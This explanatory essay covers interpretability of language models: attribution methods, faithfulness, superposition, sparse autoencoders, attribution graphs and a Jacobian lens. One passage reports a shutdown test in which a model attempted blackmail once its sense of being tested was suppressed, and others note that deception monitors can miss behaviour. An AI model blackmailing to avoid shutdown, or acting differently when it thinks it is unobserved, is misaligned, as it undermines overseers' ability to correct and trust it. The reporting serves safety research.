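# Why deep language models are hard to interpret, and how changing a model changes its explanations

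## What a language model computes and what an explanation of it claims

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Current language models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training starts with random weights. The network then predicts the next word trillions of times, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the trained network has learned and why it gives the answers it does.

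Anyone who has a language model's weights can look up every one of them and record the output of each internal component on any prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

### One review, from words to a probability

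*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as an example. Suppose someone gives a model this review followed by the words "The sentiment of this review is", and the model assigns "negative" a higher probability than "positive" as the next word.

The model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors don't yet depend on context, so "boring" has the same vector here as it would in a review that called a film "anything but boring".

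The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can draw on. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. This average determines what the head adds at the query's position. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the vector at "ok" can pick up information from "boring", and the vector at the end, where the answer has to appear, can pick up information from both.

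The feed-forward part comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to expand it, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (for example, setting the negative ones to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. People usually call the intermediate numbers the network's neurons. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide, these layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

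Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the resulting running sum the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting vector at some position, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer k add there, then after n layers the position holds

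hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

This description leaves out a rescaling step that most models apply before each part. A last matrix turns the final vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the last step is only a multiplication, the score for "negative" minus the score for "positive" is itself a sum, with one term for the starting vector and one for each part of each layer. For GPT-3, the sum has 193 terms. One could rank them and present the list as an explanation.

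### A model that is its own explanation

For some models, a list of words and their weights is a sufficient explanation. A linear word-count classifier gives each word in its vocabulary one weight, multiplies the weight by the number of times the word occurs, and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "boring" has the weight −2.1, "ok" +0.6, "visually" +0.3 and all other words zero. A review that contains each of these three words once scores −1.2, which the logistic function converts into a probability of about 0.23 that the review is positive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". In a linear model, the size and sign of each weight directly indicate its contribution (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, 2026).

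Even linear models can be hard to interpret. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that they are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, because no person can work through the calculation when there are enough inputs, and individual weights lose any familiar meaning when the inputs are heavily engineered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make a similar point in *Why Should I Trust You?* about predictions to which hundreds or thousands of words contribute. Size alone can therefore make a model too hard for a person to follow, and a large language model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions. A transformer also uses a very large part of its weights on any text, while a linear classifier with fifty thousand weights uses only seven of them on a seven-word review.

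A more interesting difficulty than size is that the entries of the residual stream have no labels, unlike the weight −2.1, which belongs to the word "boring". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole vector space and adjust every matrix to match, which would change every entry but leave the model's behavior the same. So the four-hundredth number in the vector has no meaning of its own. Neurons in the feed-forward layers are somewhat more likely to have meanings of their own, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. However, many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

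In the linear classifier, "boring" subtracts 2.1 points in every review. The effect of a weight in the tenth layer of a transformer depends on the input and on all the other weights. The weight multiplies whatever the first nine layers have produced, and the attention shares, which determine what mixes with what, also depend on the text. The 193 terms depend on the input and the other weights too. If the feed-forward part of layer 60 adds a lot to "negative", the reader learns where a large number appeared, but not what in the earlier layers made it large.

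Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to this stream as it has dimensions. Disabling a component also doesn't always reveal what it does. Quanta Magazine describes models in which several independent clusters of components do exactly the same thing, and cases in which other components took over the function of one that researchers had disabled.

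### What an explanation would claim about the review

An explanation of a large model therefore has to be smaller than the model, and whoever produces it has to decide what to leave out. Three kinds of explanation are relevant here.

An attribution scores each input token by its importance to the output. For the review, it might give "boring" a large negative score, "ok" a small positive one, and the other tokens scores near zero. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes ways to get such scores. The simplest of these is to delete or mask one token at a time and record how much the probability changes. Gradient methods instead use calculus to compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each token's vector. They take little computation, but a tiny change to the vector for "boring" is not the same as removing the word.

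LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a small linear classifier to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The classifier's weights are the explanation. In effect, LIME replaces the transformer with a readable model that only has to match it on texts similar to this review.

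SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words one at a time, notes how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. The order matters whenever words interact. Say, with invented numbers again and only two words to consider, that the model gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 with neither word, 0.7 with "ok" alone, 0.1 with "boring" alone and 0.2 with both:

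| Order of arrival | Change due to "boring" | Change due to "ok" |
|---|---|---|
| "boring", then "ok" | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| "ok", then "boring" | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | −0.45 | +0.15 |

The two scores add up to −0.30, the change from 0.5 to 0.2. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this averaging satisfies three conditions together: the scores sum to the output, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. For a linear classifier with independent inputs, a word's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its count and its average count, so SHAP gives the same explanation as the classifier's own weights. The proof assumes we have already decided what the model's output "without" a word is. With a language model, we could delete the word, mask it, or average over substitutes. Exact computation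 is also infeasible for long texts because the number of word subsets doubles with each added word, so practical versions use a sample of the subsets.

These methods explain a prediction only in terms of the input. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attribution indicates which parts of the input matter to a prediction but not necessarily how the model processes them.

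Some explanations try to identify the internal parts a model uses, and sentiment is a well-studied case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that across a range of models, a single direction in activation space (the space of the network's intermediate vectors) mostly captures sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. They then removed that direction while a model classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is drawn from film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone. The model apparently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it.

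An account of this type, applied to the review, would claim that "boring" moves the residual stream towards the negative end of the direction, that attention carries the result to later positions, and that the last layers convert it into a higher score for "negative". An experimenter can test this causal claim by intervening inside the network. The account is also partial. About a quarter of the above-chance accuracy remained after the removal, so something else was probably carrying sentiment too. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is motivated by the suspicion that one direction may not fully capture sentiment.

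The easiest explanation to obtain is a self-explanation, which the model writes when asked. In the example from Agarwal and colleagues, the model might single out "boring" as the important word, or say that the answer would have been positive with "great" in its place. It may also write out a chain of thought before it answers. Self-explanations are the easiest explanations to read and can mention things that word-by-word scores cannot express. But the model produces them as it produces all its text, one probable token after another. When the explanation comes after the answer, nothing in that procedure ensures that it matches the computation that made "negative" more probable than "positive".

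All three kinds of explanation may well single out the word "boring" yet make different claims about the computation. The attribution claims that the output would change if the word were removed. The internal account claims that a particular direction carries the word's effect. The self-explanation's claim about the computation is often unclear, which makes it hard to refute.

### Faithful and plausible

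Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They concede that a model's "reasoning process" has no settled definition, and much of the later dispute stems from this. The distinction is still useful because an explanation can have either property without the other.

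Their own example of plausibility alone is a system with an added component that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. The component will produce the sort of thing a person would say about a boring film, but the classifier next to it may not have relied on the same considerations. Agarwal and colleagues show a language model doing something similar. The question was whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and gave the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. With the two options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and gave the explanation that midfielders like Silva do not typically take throw-ins. Each explanation reads well enough alone, but together they suggest that the option's position had a good deal to do with the answer, and neither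 mentions it.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the reverse case in a classifier they trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are absurd reasons for thinking that a text is about atheism. But they were a good guide to the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who judged explanations by how sensible they seemed would have rejected this one and kept the classifier.

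Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation of it.

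Researchers have to test faithfulness on the model itself, for instance by deleting the words an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation smaller than the model must lose information, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as yes or no. That seems right, though it leaves open how faithful an explanation must be for a given purpose.

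### Four views of the difficulty

Researchers disagree about why the model's response to the film review is hard to explain. Some think the network contains an intelligible account of it, encoded in overlapping directions that ordinary training produces, and that people can decode it afterwards with good enough tools. Others think decoding comes too late, and that developers should train models under constraints that keep the parts readable from the start, such as having most weights equal to zero. A third group doubts that there is one right account to find, since quite different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. A fourth holds that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict what the model will do with further reviews, whether or not it mirrors the computation.

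People who hold these views can agree on every number in the residual stream and still disagree about whether the tools, the model or the demand for explanation would have to change.

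## The view that meaning is hidden in overlapping codes and can be recovered after training

The interpretability group at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tries to decode networks after ordinary training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay for general readers, Anthropic co-founder Amodei describes the goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan of a finished model that would probably find a wide range of problems, including any tendency to lie. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this goal within five to ten years. His optimism rests on the theory that networks are hard to read because their codes for meaning overlap.

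### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts, and in image models researchers often found them there. Amodei recounts that early work found neurons that detect wheels and others that detect cars, and that a car detector's activity depends partly on whether wheel detectors are active below the car. Anyone who knows what these neurons respond to can understand the connection between them as a sensible rule.

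Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021 and found some neurons of this kind, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". The method fails on polysemantic neurons like these. Suppose one neuron is active on complaints, cooking times and Portuguese verbs. Its activity on the film review wouldn't show which of the three the network had detected, and every weight leading out of it would apply to all three.

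Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a short introduction for businesses, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which, with exceptions like "I", have meaning only in combination. The comparison also suggests why a network might work this way, since a few letters can form many words.

Superposition is the more exact version of that idea. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore give far more than 1,000 features a direction each if those directions can overlap slightly. The neurons are the axes of the space, and a feature's direction usually has components along many of them, so each neuron takes part in many features.

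### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training really does produce such overlap, at least in networks small enough to check completely. The input to their toy model is a list x of n numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. In a language model, a feature might be a reference to a particular famous person. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and the network then tries to recover the original from it:

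x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants that training also adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two of these directions. A diagonal entry is 1 if the feature's direction has length one. An off-diagonal entry shows how much one feature leaks into the readout of another, and it is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular.

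Take three features and two dimensions, with the three directions at 120 degrees to one another like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so every feature leaks into both others with weight −0.5. With b set to zero and active features set to 1, the results are as follows:

| Active features | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
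| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, all the leakage is negative and ReLU removes it, so the network recovers that feature perfectly despite storing three features in two dimensions. When two are active, each lowers the other's recovered value by 0.5. When all three are active, the directions cancel out, and the compressed list is the same as for an empty input. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage "interference".

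The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drop feature 3, always guessing its average value. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ with overlap and p(1 − p) without it, so overlap is better when p is below one third. When features are active half the time, the error with overlap is more than twice as large (0.56 against 0.25). When they are active one time in a hundred, it is about 65 times smaller (0.00015 against 0.0099). Most conceivable features of text are much rarer than that. For example, very few sentences mention any given person.

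ReLU is essential here. Without it, even a single active feature would produce a loss of 0.5 in this arrangement, and overlap would be the worse choice at every value of p. More generally, as Elhage and colleagues explain, a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The calculation also assumes that features occur independently. If features 1 and 2 always appeared together, the triangle would return both at half strength, however rare the pair was. In the toy models, training tended to put features that occur together at right angles, where they don't interfere, and to let features that rarely occur together overlap. When there were too few dimensions for this arrangement, training merged the co-occurring features into one. So a researcher who finds a single direction for two things that usually go together can't assume that the network represents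 them separately.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the model kept only the five most important. As the features were made sparser, the model represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In larger runs with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes such as pentagons, tetrahedra and the triangle above.

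Another version also applied ReLU to the compressed list, which gave the network proper neurons. Dense features each got their own neuron, while sparser ones shared neurons. This is the best evidence the toy models give that superposition makes neurons polysemantic. A further variant computed the absolute value of its inputs while they were in superposition, so overlapping features can be used in computation as well as stored. Elhage and colleagues took this to suggest that a real network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at a time. People could read the larger network, so the task is to reconstruct it from the smaller one.

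They wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the neat geometry may be partly peculiar to the toy model. The experimenters also knew what the toy model's features were because they wrote the list x themselves, whereas nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Rebuilding the list with a sparse autoencoder

Someone who sees only the compressed activations has to find both the features' directions and their strengths. The triangle shows why this requires an extra assumption. Its three directions add up to zero, so one unit of feature 1 produces the same activation as two units of feature 1 plus one unit each of features 2 and 3, and infinitely many other combinations produce it too. The true combination is the one that uses the fewest features. If features are sparse, preferring combinations with fewer features should recover them.

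A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one place, for instance the residual stream after a certain layer. For each recorded activation h, an encoder computes a much longer list of coefficients, z, by multiplying h by a matrix, adding constants and applying a function that sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

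ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is one direction, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, Ω measures how far z is from sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and compares several ways to enforce sparsity. A common choice for Ω is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which makes most of them zero but also leaves the rest too small. TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that coefficients must pass. These technical choices also involve assumptions about the text. TopK, for instance, gives a comma and a densely argued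 clause the same number of features.

The trained dictionary has no labels, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask another language model what they have in common. Amodei mentions a feature for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and one for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total.

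Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. Anthropic briefly released a public version of Claude with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in response to almost any query. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the feature affects the output at its normal strength.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out a related weakness of labels from example passages, which describe when a feature is active but not what it changes in the computation. They instead read features from the weights, multiplying each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features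 in two Gemma models pointed to a coherent group of output tokens. When they switched such features off in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the promoted token's score changed more than it did for comparison features in at least 88% of pairs at every layer tested. The remaining features may still be meaningful. Some may influence where later attention heads attend, for example, which a topic label would miss.

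### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features present at one place in the network. For the film review, it might find "film criticism", "boredom" and "faint praise" at the last token, but it wouldn't show how the network got from these to "negative". Much of that computation happens in the feed-forward layers, whose neurons are polysemantic.

A transcoder receives the input of a feed-forward layer and tries to produce that layer's output using a long list of sparse features, so it can stand in for the layer. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to reproduce the activation it receives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where one layer might detect "Michael Jordan", another "sport", and the combination might activate a feature for a discussion of basketball.

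In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of several later layers. They call the result a replacement model. For any one prompt, they draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They hold the attention shares fixed at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one linear. A single number can therefore describe each effect, and these numbers form the graph's edges. They then remove the weak nodes and edges, leaving a diagram that a person can study.

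This improves on a list of layer contributions because it splits each layer's contribution into labeled features, with edges that link each feature to what activated it.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 application of the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed an intermediate step rather than a memorized association between the question's words and "Austin". As Amodei describes it, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is a hypothesis about the original. The researchers therefore suppressed or injected features in the original to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

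The Dallas example is a favourable case. According to Seven Mental's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of notes on the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about 25% of the prompts they tried. The researchers judged this themselves, so the figure measures how often experts felt they had learned something, not how often an explanation was verified. Amodei writes that Anthropic has found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expects a model to contain millions.

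An attribution graph also describes only one prompt, and superposition makes it difficult to explain the model's behaviour across prompts. In the triangle, WᵀW contains a weight of −0.5 between every two features. These weights exist only because three directions have to share a plane, and they change nothing when one feature is active alone, but someone reading the matrix might conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example. Their group took up attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights, because features that are inactive on the prompt drop out of the graph along with their spurious connections. But a graph of "The movie was boring but visually ok" may be little help in explaining how the model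 handles the next review.

### Directions that come with words attached

In July 2026, Anthropic's group published a method that needs neither a learned dictionary nor a separate labelling step. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask what an activation in the middle of the network would, on average, dispose the model to write. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the final residual stream at the same and later positions, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

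J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at layer ℓ. The direction for "spider" makes that token more likely to appear, now or later, across contexts in general. Averaging separates an activation's general effect on mentions of spiders from its effect in one sentence.

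Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet it ranked highly in the lens at intermediate layers. They replaced the activation's component along "spider" with one along "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the substitute in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

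Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "6", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model computes the animal before the number of legs. If the "ant" direction simply contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

These results support the view that ordinary models contain readable codes that contribute to their computation. But the codes make up only a small part of the activations. Typically about 25 of the token directions are active at a time, and combinations of them never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the token directions as a small subset of the overlapping features that the superposition hypothesis predicts. Most features in their sparse autoencoders lay outside this subset, and these were mostly low-level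 features for syntax and bookkeeping.

The subset matters despite its small size. In a further experiment on 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for each hidden intermediate without using the lens, then split it into a part built from token directions and a remainder. The first part carried only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from reactivating the token directions further on.

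When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active of these directions at each position over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step factual questions dropped to nearly zero, but sentiment classification stayed at or near its normal level. The model can apparently judge a review by some more automatic route that the lens doesn't display, so these directions may not explain how it judged the film review. In another test, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

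The method has also come closer than earlier ones to the scan Amodei hopes for. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. The lens was most useful here for showing that the model's suspicion affected its behaviour, since the model had usually stated the suspicion in its output anyway.

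The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as separate entries. Some readouts make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the layers most are noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these directions would be enough to detect misbehaviour, because well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them, as sentiment classification seems to.

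### What a dictionary gets wrong

No dictionary reproduces the activations exactly. If e is the part of h that the autoencoder misses, then h = ĥ + e, and e can contain information that the model uses. It can also spoil experiments. A researcher who changes a coefficient and feeds the rebuilt activation back into the model has changed the feature and deleted e in one step, and can't tell which of the two altered the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add the missing part back:

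h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of coefficients. Everything except the intended change now cancels out, which makes the experiment cleaner, but e is as unreadable as before. The error nodes in an attribution graph are unreadable too, so the graph doesn't explain an answer if much of the path to it runs through them.

Some of the error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary, as the triangle also shows. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the shortest combination of features that produces the activation is exactly one unit of each, so a long enough search would find it. But an autoencoder's encoder has to produce each coefficient in one pass, with one multiplication and one threshold. No choice of weights makes it return exactly 1 for feature 1 when that feature is alone, 1 when it occurs with either of the others, and 0 when it is absent. Solving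 for the best combination separately for each activation avoids this problem, and Gurnee and colleagues do this when they break activations down into token directions. This method takes more computation and helps only if the dictionary contains the right directions.

The sparsity constraint can make a dictionary learn the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "spider" by two perpendicular directions of length one. Every text about spiders is also about an animal, so the activation contains both directions, and an accurate dictionary would need two active features with coefficients that add up to 2. A dictionary could instead contain a "spider" direction that points halfway between the two. One active feature with a coefficient of about 1.41 then reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the training objective favors the smaller total. The "animal" feature now activates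 on dogs and horses but not on spiders. Researchers call this absorption, because the specialized feature has absorbed the general one. It is a serious problem for using features as detectors. A safety team that monitored a "deception" feature could miss a specific kind of deception because that kind had its own feature and the general one stayed inactive.

In a related effect called feature splitting, a concept that might have had one feature is spread over several. A larger dictionary can replace "animal" with separate features for dogs, horses and spiders, and a still larger one can have features for individual breeds. The number of features researchers find therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary they train, so the 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet shouldn't be taken as a count of the model's concepts. The theory offers little help in choosing a size, since Elhage and colleagues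 admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, which leaves open how large is sufficient.

A feature can also span more than one direction. The days of the week form a cycle, so the natural way to represent them is a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary of single directions could only approximate the circle by placing several entries around it. Each entry might get a sensible label, but the reader would still miss that the entries belong together and that Sunday is next to Monday.

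Proponents generally treat these as engineering problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues review dictionaries that learn coarse and fine features together at nested scales, others in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and others whose basic units are subspaces or curved surfaces. Elhage and colleagues had already argued that linear directions are the natural format for a network made mostly of linear operations, and that apparent exceptions may be linear once one picks the right features. That second claim is hard to refute, which is a weakness. Amodei argues, more practically, that interpretability isn't all or nothing and that each advance improves the ability to diagnose problems. He cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

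His argument is reasonable for diagnosis, because an incomplete dictionary can still reveal a planted flaw. The claim that these methods recover the model's own code is much stronger. Even in artificial data where a true code exists, success depends on settings that nobody would know how to choose for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 known features in which a TopK autoencoder that kept 20 coefficients per input recovered 98.4% of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. A real model has no list of known features to check the result against, so critics have used indirect tests, such as running the same procedure on networks with random weights.

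## The view that readability must be built into the model

A dictionary learned after training can misdescribe the model, because ordinary training doesn't require the model to have parts that match the dictionary's entries. Some researchers conclude that developers should change the model instead. In their view, language models are opaque because designers chose architectures for performance and trained them only to predict text. If so, a different architecture or training objective could produce a model whose own parts people can understand.

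### Early attempts

Rudin gave this view its best-known statement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, she argues, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong for some inputs, and a judge or doctor can't tell which ones. She also disputes that readable models predict worse, at least on structured data with meaningful columns. In her example, a short list of if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

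Unlike a table of data, text has no columns, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can continue an arbitrary paragraph. Researchers who want readable language models have therefore kept the neural network and constrained it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups these attempts by five design principles, including aligning internal parts with named concepts and making activity inside the network sparse.

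Researchers tried early on to make attention easier to read. The usual softmax formula gives every token some share of a head's attention, however small. An alternative called sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the shares add up to one. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives shares of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, and sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Even if a head reading the film review attended only to "boring" and "ok", other words could still have affected the model's output.

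In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested whether sparse attention makes a model easier to interpret. Attention beyond the first layer works on vectors that already mix information from several tokens, so an attention weight of zero at "movie" doesn't show that the word had no influence. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between a word and the internal vector at its position, with or without sparse attention. They concluded that sparsity may even make attention less plausible as an explanation.

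A second approach puts the explanation into the training objective. People mark which words should matter, and training penalizes attributions that disagree with them:

L = L_task + λ·Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attribution of token i, rᵢ is the attribution people want it to have, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used a version in which annotators mark inputs that should be irrelevant, and training pushes the model's gradients for those inputs towards zero. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", an annotator could mark that word as irrelevant.

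Penalizing a model during training when its attributions disagree with the words people marked as important can remove a known shortcut. But the penalty acts on what the attribution method measures, which may differ from what the model relies on. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a text classifier with a second network that dominated its gradients while barely changing its predictions. They built this mismatch deliberately, and ordinary training may never produce one so extreme. Still, it shows that a model can satisfy a penalty on gradients without using the marked words, so the penalty may make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

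Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked on the neurons themselves in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). Ordinary activation functions treat each neuron separately. Theirs, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on all the inputs in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The SoLU activation function turns inputs of 3, 1 and 0 into about 2.5, 0.1 and 0. The largest input keeps most of its size and the others shrink to almost nothing, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many neurons. In blinded comparisons, people found more neurons easy to interpret in SoLU models than in ordinary models, and the two kinds of model predicted text about equally well.

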